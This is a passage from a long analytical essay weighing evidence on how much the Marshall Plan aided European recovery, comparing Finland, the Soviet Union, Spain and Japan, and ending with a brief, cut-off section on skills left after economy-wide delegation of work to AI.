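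A country that could have recovered without American aid might still have needed to buy American coal and cotton, or to learn American methods. People who argue about the Marshall Plan often use evidence about one of these needs to draw conclusions about another.

### The growth arithmetic

An economy that invests more grows faster, and how much faster depends on what the new capital yields:

extra growth = extra investment as a share of output × return on capital

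Suppose a country receives aid worth 2 percent of its output and invests all of it. If each $100 of new capital raises output by $15 to $25 a year, the aid adds 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth while it lasts.

Crafts (2011), in *The Marshall Plan: A Reality Check*, used standard assumptions to reach a similar maximum, 0.35 percentage points of extra growth. He took a country's capital stock to be worth about two years' output, so extra investment of 2 percent of output enlarges the stock by 1 percent. He also assumed that 1 percent more capital raises output by 0.35 percent. Together, these assumptions imply a return on capital of 17.5 percent.

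Countries did not invest all the aid. Eichengreen and Uzan (1992), in *The Marshall Plan*, compared sixteen industrial countries, ten of which received Marshall aid, and estimated that each dollar of aid raised investment by 36 cents the following year. Aid worth 2 percent of output would therefore raise investment by 0.72 percent of output. They calculated that this would add 0.3 percentage points to growth, leaving out Norway, which invested heavily for modest results. The implied return on the extra investment is above 40 percent. They found much less extra investment than Crafts's maximum allows but a much higher return on it, so the two estimates of added growth are similar.

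The high return is the less certain half of the estimate. In several of the regressions, investment had no clear effect on growth. In a simulation where aid worked only through investment, the trade balance and government spending, it added less than 0.1 percent to output. De Long and Eichengreen (1991), in *The Marshall Plan: History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program*, estimated a larger gain from investment of half a percentage point a year, which would have left national income about 2 percent higher after four years. Industrial output in the participating countries rose by 55 percent between 1947 and 1951, so the gain from investment can't be the main explanation.

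At first sight, comparing countries does not show a larger effect. The aid figures below come from Crafts, and the output figures come from Eichengreen and Uzan, who took them from a 1951 American report.

| Country | Aid as a share of GDP | Industrial output in 1947 (1938 = 100) | Rise in industrial output, 1947–51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 1.5% | 34 | 212% |
| Austria | 5.7% | 55 | 169% |
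| Italy | 2.3% | 93 | 54% |
| Netherlands | 4.0% | 94 | 56% |
| France | 2.2% | 99 | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 1.8% | 110 | 32% |
| Norway | 2.5% | 115 | 33% |
| Denmark | 2.2% | 119 | 34% |
| Sweden | 0.4% | 142 | 21% |

(The published table gives rises of 312 percent for West Germany and 269 percent for Austria, but those figures are output in 1951 as a percentage of output in 1947.)

Countries whose output had fallen further by 1947 almost always grew faster afterwards. Growth was not as clearly related to aid. West Germany received less aid relative to its output than the Netherlands but grew several times as fast. Jánossy's reconstruction thesis would predict this pattern. Aid may still have helped, because the United States gave more to countries with larger dollar deficits, and those countries might have done worse without it.

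Eichengreen and Uzan tried to allow for such differences, and they found a much larger effect once they let aid affect growth by any route. Austria received aid worth 7 percent of its output in 1948, and they estimated that this raised its growth the next year by 7 percentage points. Much of the gain was temporary. In quarterly figures running to 1955, aid first raised industrial production and then lowered it by about as much, compared with what it would otherwise have been, so countries recovered sooner but did not end up permanently richer.

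The economist Nicholas Crafts, who commented on their paper when it appeared, suspected that the aid figures reflected how much rebuilding each country had to do, since countries with more to rebuild received more aid and also had more room to grow. The regressions included each country's output relative to 1938 and to the United States, but he doubted that this was enough.

The same doubt applies to their most striking result. They estimated that aid worth 2 percent of output raised output by 4.6 percent the next year if the government spent the matching counterpart funds on production, and by only 0.3 percent if it didn't. But governments didn't choose these uses at random. Britain retired debt because it had full employment, while Italy and West Germany had workers to spare, and this probably explains some of the difference between the two estimates.

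All these estimates predate the retracted Italian study of management visits, so they do not depend on it. Newer surveys need more care. For example, *The Marshall Plan: Then and Now* (Kedrosky and Mokyr 2025), a World Bank working paper, cites Bianchi and Giorcelli's unverified study of aid to Italian provinces as well as both papers that Eichengreen co-wrote.

### Milward's argument about imports

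Alan Milward argued in his 1984 history of the reconstruction that most countries could have kept importing capital goods without Marshall aid by cutting their other dollar imports. According to Eichengreen's summary in *A Marshall Plan for the East* (1993), Milward thought that European governments had started ambitious investment programmes and by 1947 had run out of foreign currency to pay for them. On this view, the dollar crisis was partly a result of recovery and a sign that it was going well.

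The output figures give him good support. Europe's industrial output rose by 15 percent between 1946 and 1947, 16 percent the next year, when Marshall goods began to arrive, and 14 percent the year after that, so growth did not visibly accelerate. A defender of the aid could reply that growth normally slows once the easy repairs are over, so holding it steady was an achievement. That is possible, but it credits the aid with preventing a slowdown that nobody observed.

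A simple example illustrates Milward's point about imports. Suppose a country buys $600 million of American goods, including $100 million of machinery, and pays for $200 million of the total with aid. Without the aid, it has $400 million to spend. It can still buy all the machinery if it cuts its other purchases from $500 million to $300 million.

Some of those cuts would not have hurt industry. Tobacco made up 8 percent of Britain's aid, while machinery and vehicles made up only 6 percent. But a 40 percent cut in everything else would also have reduced food imports. In 1946, United Nations experts estimated that more than 140 million Europeans were getting fewer than 2,000 calories a day and another 100 million fewer than 1,500, while a physically active man needed at least 3,200. Paul Hoffman of the ECA told senators that in some cases the most important recovery item was a little more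 food, to get a little more work out of people. If a government had bought machinery instead of wheat, its workers might have been too hungry to operate it.

The food objection to Milward is therefore strongest for 1948. Farm output in the OEEC countries was 81 percent of its prewar level in the 1947–48 season, but 95 percent a year later and 104 percent the year after that. By 1950 a government could have cut food imports with much less harm.

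His claim was also only about most countries, so it allows for exceptions. *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014) quotes the Dutch foreign minister from 1948 to 1952, who called the plan "the only way in which we could have overcome our difficulties". He was hardly a neutral witness, but the Netherlands did receive aid worth 4 percent of its output, about twice the usual share. Without it, the country would have had to make much deeper cuts than Britain or France.

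Eichengreen and Uzan found some statistical support for the idea that countries could have adjusted. An extra dollar of aid widened a country's trade deficit by only 12 cents, so without it the country would apparently have come close to managing by exporting more or importing less. Martin Hellwig, another economist who commented on their paper, pointed out that total exports and imports don't show which currencies a country earned, so a country with a modest overall deficit could still have no dollars for the imports it needed. Belgium, for example, sold coal and steel to its neighbours but couldn't use their money to buy raw materials in the United States.

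### Cotton, coal and other bottlenecks

Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim made the best-documented case that a few missing inputs could have stopped much larger amounts of production. They studied cotton in Germany, which had a large textile industry but grew no cotton. They compared the output of cotton textiles with imports of raw cotton and concluded that the mills must have used up almost all their stocks by the autumn of 1948, according to *Germany and the Political Economy of the Marshall Plan, 1947-1952* (Berger and Ritschl, 1995).

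A mill owner would not normally let that happen. Borchardt and Buchheim inferred that the owners had kept their mills running because they knew Marshall cotton was on its way. If so, the aid raised output before it arrived. When the deliveries were late that November, German newspapers speculated that textile production was about to collapse. Werner Abelshauser, the leading German sceptic about the Marshall Plan, later accepted that cotton had been a bottleneck.

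Sometimes a firm needed only a small amount of imported supplies. The bicycle maker Hede Nielsen had enough kroner to buy ball bearings but could find no seller who would accept them. The company's home government arranged for $1,200 worth of bearings to be flown in from the United States, and the factory stayed open. This case shows how aid could help a firm that couldn't buy supplies with its own currency, but not how many firms were in the same position.

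De Long and Eichengreen tried to find out for coal, which was the most important bottleneck. Western Europe imported about 7 percent of its coal from the United States during the Marshall years. Suppose half of the economy depended on coal and couldn't use anything else. Losing that coal would then cost

0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035

or 3.5 percent of output. This leaves out knock-on effects, since less coal means less steel, and less steel means fewer machines.

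To include those effects, they used an input-output table for Italy in 1950, which recorded how much each of sixteen sectors bought from the others. They removed the $72 million of coal that Italy had imported under the Marshall Plan and cut production until the remaining coal was enough. Industrial output fell by 6.8 percent and transport by 7.3 percent. Farming and services were unaffected, so the loss to the whole economy was 3.2 percent of a year's output. Berger and Ritschl cite this research as giving about 9 percent for Italy, but that doesn't match the original. In a similar calculation for France, reported by Eichengreen, Steven Schran removed every import that the Marshall Plan had financed and found that output could have fallen by as much as 9 percent in the first year.

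These figures are upper limits because the method assumes that no factory could use less fuel or switch to a different fuel, that idle workers found no other work, and that governments would not have spent their remaining dollars on coal first. De Long and Eichengreen add that few bottlenecks were left by 1948, although they accept that bottlenecks may have mattered a great deal before then, when other American aid helped to clear them.

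Still, a one-year loss of 3 percent, let alone 9, is much larger than the few tenths of a point that aid added through investment. If the true effect was even a third of the French figure, the aid's most valuable effect in 1948 was keeping existing factories supplied. That benefit would have shrunk quickly as European mines and farms recovered.

### The dispute over West Germany

Abelshauser's broader case against the Marshall Plan was that West Germany's recovery began in 1947, once the occupation authorities had cleared the transport bottleneck, whereas Marshall goods did not arrive until the end of 1948. The official figures fit his account poorly, because they show output jumping around the time of the currency reform of June 1948. The reform introduced the Deutschmark, and the authorities in the American and British zones also freed many prices.

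Abelshauser argued that most of the leap in production was an illusion, because firms had hidden part of their output from the planners before the reform. He estimated their true output from the supply of electricity, which the Allies watched closely. He assumed that each unit of electricity always yielded the same amount of industrial output. This method gave much higher production before the reform and almost no leap after it.

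Albrecht Ritschl repeated the exercise in 1985 and found that the electricity supply had jumped at the time of the currency reform. If firms had suddenly started to declare production they used to hide, reported output should also have jumped relative to electricity, but it had not once he allowed for gradually rising productivity. The French zone provides another clue, since it got the new currency but kept more of its controls, and its output did not jump in the same way.

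Ritschl's argument is stronger, and the leap was probably real. But it is better evidence for the effect of the currency reform and free prices than for that of Marshall aid, very little of which had arrived by June. Mill owners who expected American cotton may have been more confident about producing, as Borchardt and Buchheim thought, but nobody has been able to separate that effect from the reform's.

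Abelshauser's point about timing also holds only if the Marshall Plan is considered separately from other aid. Foreign aid to West Germany came to $600 million in 1947, $1,020 million in 1948 and $955 million in 1949, mostly from the separate American programme for occupied areas and from Britain. Over those three years it paid for most of the country's imports. So West Germany might have managed without the Marshall Plan if the older programmes had continued, but the timing is no evidence that it could have managed without any foreign aid.

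Borchardt and Buchheim also thought that counterpart funds were important for German power stations. The funds never accounted for more than 7.8 percent of West Germany's fixed investment in any year, but their share was much higher in electricity. Berger and Ritschl accept this but point out that price controls had helped cause the shortage of money that the counterpart loans relieved. The authorities had kept electricity prices at prewar levels while costs rose, so the power companies made losses, and a cap on interest rates prevented them from borrowing on the market.

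### Incomes, inflation and market reform

De Long and Eichengreen agree with Milward that the aid was too small to do much through investment. They think it mattered because it changed economic policy.

In 1947 many European governments were holding prices down by law although people had far more money than there were goods to buy, so anyone with something to sell had good reason to wait for higher prices. Eichengreen and Uzan call this a "marketing crisis", and it fits Marshall's description of farmers who fed their grain to animals. By early 1947 much of Europe had as many cattle as before the war, yet meat was scarce because farmers were putting off slaughtering them. Eichengreen and Uzan also found signs of the crisis among Italian firms, whose stocks of goods grew in value by 9 billion lire in 1947 and then fell by 1 billion in 1948.

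The remedy was well known. Governments had to balance their budgets, stop printing money and free prices, but that meant somebody had to accept a lower income. Suppose workers, farmers, business owners and pensioners together claim 105 from an economy that produces 100, and the government prints money to cover the difference. Prices will rise until someone gives up 5. Each group has a reason to hold out in the hope that another will give in first, which economists call a war of attrition. Aid worth 2.5 would halve the sacrifice and make it easier for one group to concede.

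A small amount of aid could have had a large effect by changing European politics, but the evidence that it did is thin. Eichengreen and Uzan link the announcement of the Marshall Plan to the departure of Communist ministers from the French and Italian governments and to the austerity that followed, but both governments dropped the Communists in May 1947 and Marshall did not speak until June. The prospect of aid may have helped the new governments survive and carry out their programmes, but it can't have brought them to power.

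More generally, Hellwig saw hardly any way to separate the effect of the aid from the effect of the United States' commitment to stay in Europe. The United States was making that commitment in the late 1940s, as the Cold War was beginning and Western European politics was changing.

De Long and Eichengreen use Argentina to show what Europe may have avoided. Argentina was about as rich as continental Europe in 1950. Its president, Juan Perón, had held down farm prices to benefit city workers and put foreign trade under state control. Farmers produced less, and by the early 1950s the real value of the country's exports was only 60 percent of its already low level in the late 1930s. Argentina then lacked the foreign currency to buy machines. By 1960 its income per person was less than two-thirds of that in France or West Germany. Europe in 1947 also had militant urban workers, strong economic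 nationalism and officials who were used to running the economy by permit.

The comparison is good evidence that bad policy could waste a promising position, but much weaker evidence that France or Italy would have chosen such a policy without American money. De Long and Eichengreen themselves say that some governments already wanted a market economy and that the aid gave them room to build one.

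American pressure had mixed results. Eichengreen and Uzan examined the negotiations with France from 1948 to 1950 and found no quarter in which the French fully met an American budget target or the Americans actually suspended the release of counterpart funds. They think the French still ran smaller deficits than they would have otherwise, which is plausible if the targets were a starting point for bargaining. Crafts explains that the threat to withhold money was weak because the United States wanted moderate governments in France and Italy to stay in office. Milward's later writings went further. According to Lynch and Guirao's *The implicit theory of historical change* (2011), he believed that no country could successfully impose its model of development on another, whether by force or by aid.

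De Long and Eichengreen also credit the Marshall Plan with encouraging a social contract, in which workers limited their wage claims and firms invested the profits. They call this vital but difficult to quantify. Crafts objects that Sweden had developed such arrangements without the Marshall Plan, and that Italian wages stayed low because so many people were looking for work. His examples show that countries could get the same result without American influence, though they don't rule out that influence elsewhere.

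### The European Payments Union

The clearest example of American money changing policy is the European Payments Union, which ran from 1950 to 1958. It let European countries trade with one another without using many dollars.

Before the European Payments Union, most European trade ran on agreements between pairs of countries. France couldn't use the Belgian francs it earned to pay the Dutch, so each pair had to keep its trade roughly in balance. Suppose France owes Belgium $10 million, Belgium owes the Netherlands $10 million, and the Netherlands owes France $10 million. Under these agreements, each country must settle its debt in gold or dollars or stop buying, even though the three debts would cancel out if they were settled together.

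The union did this calculation for all its members, and the Bank for International Settlements handled the clearing, as the historian Harold James (2022) notes. This left each country with a single surplus or deficit with the union as a whole. Under the initial terms, which Eichengreen gives, the country settled this balance partly in gold or dollars and partly in credit, up to a quota equal to 15 percent of its trade with the other members in 1949.

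| Part of the quota used | Debtor pays in gold or dollars | Creditor receives in gold or dollars |
|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20–40% | 20% | 50% |
| 40–60% | 40% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 60% | 50% |
| 80–100% | 80% | 50% |

Suppose two countries each have a quota of $100 million, and one has a deficit of $40 million while the other has a surplus of the same size. The debtor pays nothing on the first $20 million and a fifth of the next $20 million, or $4 million in total. The creditor receives nothing on the first $20 million and half of the rest, or $10 million. The union has to cover the $6 million difference.

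The European Payments Union could offer generous terms because the United States had given it $350 million of working capital, less than 3 percent of all Marshall aid. These terms were meant to attract countries such as Belgium, which expected to sell more to its neighbours than it bought and did not want to be paid in credits it couldn't spend elsewhere. According to Hellwig, American money also helped overcome British resistance. The ECA supported the union even though its members might discriminate against American exports.

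Berger and Ritschl think the Marshall Plan's main purpose was to bring West Germany back as Europe's supplier of machinery, so that its neighbours would need fewer dollars. They see the shipments of goods mainly as a way to start that process. Neighbours that Germany had recently occupied needed assurance that it would trade fairly, and the Germans needed to know that foreign markets would stay open to them.

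After the Korean War began, German firms rushed to buy raw materials and West Germany ran up a large deficit. It responded by restricting imports, in cooperation with the OEEC. Berger and Ritschl argue that its partners tolerated this because they had come to believe that Germany would return to free trade. Germany's balance of payments soon improved.

The American Interest (2018) reports that the volume of trade within Europe almost doubled between 1947 and the end of 1951, and that governments had by then removed three-quarters of the import quotas they had promised to tackle. Much of this growth came before the union or would have followed from recovery anyway. Better evidence of the union's effect comes from a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Crafts reports that the union had a large positive effect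 on trade in such a model, and that trade within Europe was 2.3 times as high in 1958 as in 1950.

Crafts also cites an estimate that European integration had raised incomes by nearly 20 percent by the mid-1970s. Only part of that gain came from the union, since much of it came from the later Common Market. He thinks most countries other than Germany could have opened up their trade by another route in the early 1950s, as the dollar shortage eased. Even if the union sped up trade for only a few years, that was a good return on $350 million.

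### Aid, trade and knowledge

Whether Europe needed Marshall aid depends on what would have replaced it. Private loans were unlikely, because two-thirds of the foreign dollar bonds that Americans had bought in the 1920s went into default in the 1930s. Marshall aid continued earlier American aid at a similar annual rate, but Europeans could now plan on several years of it. If the alternative was another round of emergency relief, the Marshall Plan may have added little except that assurance. With no aid at all from 1948, Europe would have had a bad year or two, and Austria and the Netherlands would have fared worse. European governments could also have devalued their currencies earlier than they did in September 1949, which would have helped their exporters earn dollars but made imported food more expensive.

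Almost every estimate in this debate assumes that Europe could still buy American goods. In Milward's estimate, countries give up American tobacco and wheat to keep buying American machines. The Italian calculation removes American coal but leaves American cotton and oil. None of these economists tried to estimate what would have happened if the American economy had been in ruins too. Germany's mills needed foreign cotton whether or not the Germans paid for it, and grain was scarce in 1947 even with American supplies. Evidence that Europe could have managed with less aid therefore doesn't show that it could have recovered without American goods.

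The productivity missions have less statistical support than their organisers hoped. In 1996, Crafts and his colleague Stephen Broadberry compared British industries and found that those with a report from the Anglo-American Council on Productivity did not raise their productivity any faster in the early postwar years than those without one. This is not conclusive, since an industry might have asked for a mission because it was in trouble. Crafts attributes the result partly to weak competition and workers' power to block changes.

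Silberman and his co-authors claimed that firms commonly raised productivity by 25 to 50 percent after a study tour. Eichengreen suspects that national productivity centres picked the industries furthest behind, which had the most to gain from American methods with or without a tour. He thinks the missions may only have made the changes happen slightly sooner, and that competition from other European firms did more to make managers care about productivity.

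Europe could learn from the United States in other ways. American companies built factories in Europe, European engineers read American technical literature, and better-educated workers could make use of both. Crafts considers this transfer of technology an essential part of the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s, when European industry was closing the gap with America. It was less important in the first stage of recovery, when most firms were restarting work their staff already knew how to do.

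## How did countries outside the Marshall Plan rebuild?

Finland, the Soviet Union, Spain and Japan all regained their prewar output without the Marshall Plan, though Spain and Japan took until the 1950s. All four had some access to working economies abroad. Finland borrowed from Sweden and the United States, the Soviet Union took goods and machinery from the countries it had defeated, and Japan received American food and later American orders. Spain made the least use of foreign trade and credit, and it recovered slowly.

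| Country | When output regained its prewar level | Damage | Main outside supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1946 or 1948 (per head) | 2% of national wealth, plus lost territory | Swedish and American loans, timber sales to Britain |
| Soviet Union | 1948 (per head) | A third of national wealth | Reparations, dismantled plant, the last wartime aid |
| Spain | Early 1950s (industry), 1958 (farming) | Civil war of 1936–39 | Restricted trade, American aid from 1953 |
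| Japan | Mid-1950s (per head) | 40% of industrial plant and infrastructure | American aid, then American military orders |

The recovery dates come from Pihkala's *The Political Economy of Post-War Finland, 1945-1952* (1999), Harrison's *The Soviet Union after 1945* (2010), the reference series Country Studies, and Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Postwar Japan* (2017), which summarises three books.

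### Finland

Finland lost its war against the Soviet Union but escaped occupation. The fighting did little physical damage, and the loss of territory did more harm. The ceded region of Karelia had produced about a tenth of the country's industrial output and a quarter of its pulp. The 422,000 refugees from the ceded areas, 12 percent of the population, also needed new homes.

Finland needed Marshall aid as much as its neighbours did. But on 8 July 1947 the Soviet-led commission supervising the armistice called in the Finnish prime minister. It reminded him that the peace treaty still needed ratification and that Finland's war reparations terms could become harsher. Finland stayed out of the programme. Norway later received $255 million and Denmark $273 million, so the refusal may have cost Finland a similar sum.

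Finland had to send goods to the Soviet Union as war reparations. The armistice required $300 million worth at 1938 prices over six years, and the Soviet Union later reduced this to $226.5 million over eight. *War Reparations, Structural Change, and Intergenerational Mobility* (Mitrunen 2024) puts the cost at an average of 4 percent of GDP a year, while Pihkala's figures imply about 3 percent. By either estimate, Finland gave up a larger share of its output than most Marshall Plan countries received in aid as a share of theirs.

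Finland's total output passed its prewar level in 1946. Pihkala finds that output per head did so only in 1948, whereas Harrison's international figures give 1946. Marshall aid could have done little for Finland by either date.

Finland received other foreign help much earlier. In the winter of 1944–45 Sweden supplied 150,000 tons of grain, as well as sugar, coal and coke, and accounted for three-quarters of Finland's shrunken foreign trade. Britain badly needed timber and agreed in 1945 to sell Finland raw materials and pay partly in dollars. Between 1945 and 1948 Finland borrowed a net $126 million abroad in long-term loans. Mitrunen calculates that this would have covered about 60 percent of the reparations in the early years.

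The Americans at first refused to lend to Finland. Their loans after the First World War had ended up financing German reparations, and they did not want to pay for Finland's reparations to the Soviet Union. Pihkala quotes a reply asking why anyone expected the United States "to give money to the Finnish mousetrap". *Credits of Export-Import Bank to Finland, 1945-48* (Heikkilä 1982) describes how, once they agreed to lend, the Americans tried to keep the credits from paying for reparations. They cut the iron and steel on Finland's list of requested goods from almost 99,000 tons to 50,000, so that the metal would go to general rebuilding and not to the Soviet Union.

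Loans from the US Export-Import Bank helped Finnish sawmills and paper mills export more, and Finland spent the earnings on raw materials and machines for the factories that made reparations goods. By the end of 1948 the bank had authorised $135 million for Finland, compared with $61 million for Norway and $30 million for Denmark, although the Finnish total appears to include loans from 1939 and 1940.

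Finland also gained indirectly from the Marshall Plan, since the recipients bought its timber and paper. A $10 million American loan in November 1948 was meant to increase its exports to those countries in particular. Finland is therefore not a clear example of a country unaffected by the programme.

Finland also had to learn new kinds of work. Two-thirds of the reparations were to be metal goods such as ships, locomotives and cables, but the metal industry had supplied only about 2 percent of prewar exports. Finnish yards built 14 large ships between 1924 and 1938, and 581 between 1944 and 1952.

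A Finnish state agency, Soteva, gave each order to the factory with the most relevant experience. It paid up to half the price in advance, supplied engineering help and handled the legal work for foreign production licences. Soteva and the companies ran training programmes, and new vocational schools and technical colleges opened. Soviet inspectors enforced high standards. Arms factories switched to related products. A machine-gun works made sewing machines, and cannon factories made parts for locomotives and paper-making machinery. The Finns had a base to build on, but this work went well beyond what they had done before the war.

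Mitrunen finds that the new skills and plant lasted. Up to 1970, the industries that had made reparations goods grew faster than other Finnish manufacturing. To check whether shipbuilding and engineering were booming everywhere, he also compared the Finnish industries with the same ones in Norway, which paid no reparations, and estimated a similar effect. His results are based on official production statistics and do not depend on the retracted Italian study, which he cites as related work.

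Finland's reparations are good evidence that a country can build up an industry quickly when the state guarantees orders and pays for training. The study doesn't show that the reparations made Finland richer overall, because it compares some industries and districts with others. Reparations took a quarter of state spending from 1945 to 1947, money Finland could have spent on something else.

### The Soviet Union

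The war killed one in eight Soviet citizens and destroyed about a third of the country's wealth, yet income per head regained its 1938 level in 1948. With so many dead, output per head would recover sooner than total output, but total output seems to have recovered by then too. *World War II and Soviet Economic Growth, 1940-1953* (Linz, 1984) reproduces the official index of national income, which rose from 78 in 1946 to 116 in 1948, taking 1940 as 100. Official Soviet figures should be treated with caution, but *Post-war economy of the USSR* (Fomin, 2023) reports that Soviet and foreign studies agree the economy had recovered by 1948 at the latest.

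The Soviet Union took no Marshall aid, but it received large reparations and foreign aid between 1945 and 1953. Linz starts from an estimate that these were worth $9.1 billion at 1938 prices, or $21.2 billion at current prices. The aid included relief from UNRRA and the last deliveries of Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies for allies.

To compare these sums with Soviet national income, Linz had to convert them into roubles. The official exchange rate was meaningless, so she tried rates from 0.5 to 3.5 roubles to the dollar. National income over the nine years totalled 577.7 billion roubles, which gives a very wide range:

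9.1 × 0.5 = 4.6 billion roubles, or 0.8 percent

21.2 × 3.5 = 74.2 billion roubles, or 12.8 percent

Linz thinks the lower exchange rates are more meaningful. The lowest comes from dividing the Soviet valuation of Lend-Lease, 5 billion roubles, by the American one, $11 billion. But Soviet officials had good reason to play down American help, and if they did, this rate also understates the reparations. The dollar estimates also leave out the labour of prisoners of war and the machinery that Soviet forces removed before the war ended. The true contribution was therefore probably well above 1 percent, which would make it comparable with Marshall aid to many Western countries.

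Linz assumes that the Soviet Union could have received at most $3.2 billion in Marshall aid, as much as Britain did, plus a $1 billion American loan that the two governments had discussed. Together these come to about a fifth of the $21.2 billion. She argues that the United States was offering the aid and the loan as a substitute for reparations, and concludes that Stalin was "perfectly rational" to refuse.

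Linz is persuasive about the quantities. In 1944 the economist Wassily Leontief had reached a similar result for American intelligence, calculating that credits of $1.5 billion a year for three years would speed up Soviet reconstruction by only a few months. Her argument is less persuasive about the quality of the goods. She accepts that American equipment could have relieved particular bottlenecks, in power stations or transport for example, and that the reparations did not include the latest technology.

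Unlike Finland or the Netherlands, the Soviet Union also had a large industrial region that the Germans never reached. In 1941 the Germans occupied or cut off land that held 40 percent of the population and a third of the state's industrial and other fixed capital. Between July and November of that year Soviet authorities moved 1,523 factories east, and by 1944 industrial output there had more than doubled. When the western regions began to rebuild, the country still had factories, engineers and trained workers elsewhere.

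The Soviet Union's eastern base had grown mostly in weapons production, workers had put up many of its buildings in a hurry, and its output of food, timber and building materials had fallen. But it had kept working and provided some of the support that Western Europe got from the United States, so the Soviet Union could recover with less foreign help.

Harrison explains the Soviet recovery with Jánossy's argument that an economy grows fast when it is far below its potential. The Soviet economy was particularly far below its potential because, when Germany invaded, it had not fully recovered from the First World War, the civil war, the seizure of peasant farms and the purges of 1937. Central planning does not obviously deserve the credit, because Harrison finds that Soviet institutions were, if anything, worse after the war than before it: more secretive, more centralised and more dependent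 on forced labour.

The measured rate of Soviet growth depends heavily on the dates chosen. Output per worker grew by 3.8 percent a year from 1946 to 1961, but by only 2.0 percent from 1928 to 1973, and by 1.3 percent if the series starts in 1913. Harrison considers the fast postwar growth a temporary spurt. His explanation fits the later slowdown, but the size of the backlog depends on which of these trends is used. Fomin thinks economic historians still cannot fully explain the Soviet success.

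### Spain

Spain stayed out of the Second World War but had just fought a civil war, so measures of its recovery depend heavily on which prewar year is used. Harrison finds that Spanish incomes never fell below their prewar level, but his prewar year is 1938, when the civil war was still going on. Compared with the years before the civil war, industrial output recovered only in the early 1950s, and farm output stayed lower until 1958. In the early 1950s, GDP per head was barely 40 percent of the Western European average.

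The participating countries left Spain out of the Marshall Plan because of General Franco's dictatorship and its ties to the defeated Axis powers. Franco's government also tried to make the country self-sufficient and tightly controlled trade. Carrasco-Gallego (2011) estimates that restricting trade cost Spain 8 percent of GDP, with an upper limit of 26 percent for 1947 to 1955, which he considers the main years of isolation.

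Even the lower figure is much larger than most estimates of what Marshall aid added to growth elsewhere. But it measures the loss from restricted trade, whether Spain or other countries restricted it. Spain would have avoided much of this loss if it had traded freely, even without grants, and it might have wasted any grants if it had kept its controls.

Isolation probably slowed the spread of know-how too. Prados de la Escosura and Sanz find that Spain did not fully catch up in the 1950s, as a comparison with Germany and Italy suggests. They argue that countries that stayed closed and did not compete abroad could not share in the productivity gains of the leading economies. Spain had the same working economies around it as its neighbours did, but made less use of them.

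Spain received American help after September 1953, when it allowed the United States to build military bases there. A history of the period by the Spanish bank BBVA describes three agreements, including one that promised more than $450 million of war materials and another that promised economic assistance. Technical assistance followed. Industrial output had already regained its earlier level, or was about to, so the aid can't have contributed much to that recovery.

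American aid may have helped Spain's later recovery. Spanish historians had mostly assumed that it worked by supplying scarce materials, as American coal and cotton had elsewhere. *The Political Economy of Conditional Foreign Aid to Spain, 1950-1963* (Calvo-Gonzalez 2002) tested this with an input-output analysis and found that the materials mattered less than claimed. An earlier article, *¡Bienvenido, Míster Marshall!* (Calvo González 2001), suggests that American backing made the regime's economic policy more credible, which encouraged firms to invest. The article presents this only as a plausible first case. Investors' expectations in 1954 are hard to measure, and Spain was changing its policies at the same time.

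### Japan

Japan's GDP per head was 42 percent lower in 1946 than in 1939. Unlike the other three countries, Japan had American forces running its occupation, and they brought in food from the start. Lumen Learning's teaching text *Economic Growth after WWII* puts American aid during the occupation, 59 percent of it food, at about $1.9 billion, or 4 percent of Japan's national product. That share is about twice what a typical Marshall country received.

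*Japan's Postwar Economy*, a study with figures up to 1957, puts direct aid slightly higher, at $2,111 million. It also counts $4,122 million of "special procurement" in the later years, which was mostly American spending on materials and services for US forces. Special procurement brought in about $800 million a year during the Korean War, according to Chung's *Japan's Special Procurement in the 1950s and the Cold War Structure*. After the armistice the Japanese government looked for ways to replace this income, and orders financed by American foreign aid brought in $400 million to $500 million a year in the late 1950s.

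The total is nearly half as much as the United States gave to all the Marshall Plan countries together, though over a longer period. Japanese firms had to earn the procurement dollars by making goods and doing repairs. These dollars let Japan import far more than its ordinary exports would have paid for and still build up $1.5 billion of reserves. Procurement dealt with the same dollar shortage that Marshall grants had covered in Europe, and it also kept Japanese factories busy.

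Output was already rising before the fighting in Korea began in June 1950, so the war orders did not start the recovery, though they probably made it faster and steadier. From the start of the war until 1957, industrial activity rose by 158 percent and real national income by 58 percent.

Japanese business leaders founded the Japan Productivity Center in 1955, with American support, and it sent teams to study American companies much as the European centres had done. Japan's income per head had by then returned to about its prewar level, so the visits came too late to explain that recovery. They could have contributed to the long boom that followed, when Japanese firms were adopting methods new to them, but Japan's growth after 1955 is weak evidence for the effect of any one programme.

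Japan was formally outside the Marshall Plan, but it depended on the American economy at least as much as most of the countries in the plan did. In 1956 it still bought a third of its imports from the United States.

### Comparing recoveries

Harrison's figures for income per head show no advantage for countries that received Marshall aid. Finland, which was outside the plan, passed its 1938 level in 1946, as Norway and Denmark did. The Soviet Union, also outside the plan, did so in 1948, along with Belgium and the Netherlands, but France took until 1949 and Italy and Austria until 1950. These dates don't show that the aid slowed France down, because French income per head in 1945 was lower than in any year since 1895. Soviet income had fallen only to its level of about ten years earlier, partly because it had grown so fast before the war.

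A fairer test would compare two similar countries, and Finland and Norway come closest. Both were small northern countries with similar GDP per head in 1944, but Norway received Marshall aid while Finland paid reparations. On Harrison's dates, however, both had recovered before the Marshall Plan began, so comparing them can't show whether it helped countries recover. Their growth after 1948 would also be hard to compare, because Finland was also resettling refugees and building up heavy industry under Soviet orders.

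People's lives could also differ greatly between countries with similar output. After the 1946 harvest failed, about one and a half million Soviet people died in a famine, while Stalin's government continued to prioritize heavy industry. Finland's elected government rationed food and raised the wages of the worst-paid. A dictatorship may be able to do without foreign grain by letting people starve, but that doesn't show the grain was unnecessary.

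Soviet Russia after its civil war is perhaps the closest case in this literature to a country recovering without any outside economy, though it could still buy foreign machinery and hire foreign engineers. It had repudiated the old government's foreign debts, which made lenders wary. Average incomes took seven to ten years of peace to regain their 1913 level, compared with about three years for the recovery after 1945. Lack of credit may have been one reason, but by Harrison's account the economy was also in far worse shape in 1921 than in 1945.

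## What would be left to rebuild from after economy-wide AI delegation?

If an economy that had handed most of its work to AI lost the AI, it could still have better buildings, machines and records than Europe had in 1947. But it would have far fewer people who knew how to do the work. If other countries had delegated their work too, it couldn't bring in such people from abroad, which even Soviet Russia did after its civil war.

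This is a hypothesis. No country has come close to delegating its whole economy to AI, and the evidence that people lose skills by using it comes mostly from short experiments and one disputed study of doctors.

### The delegation scenario

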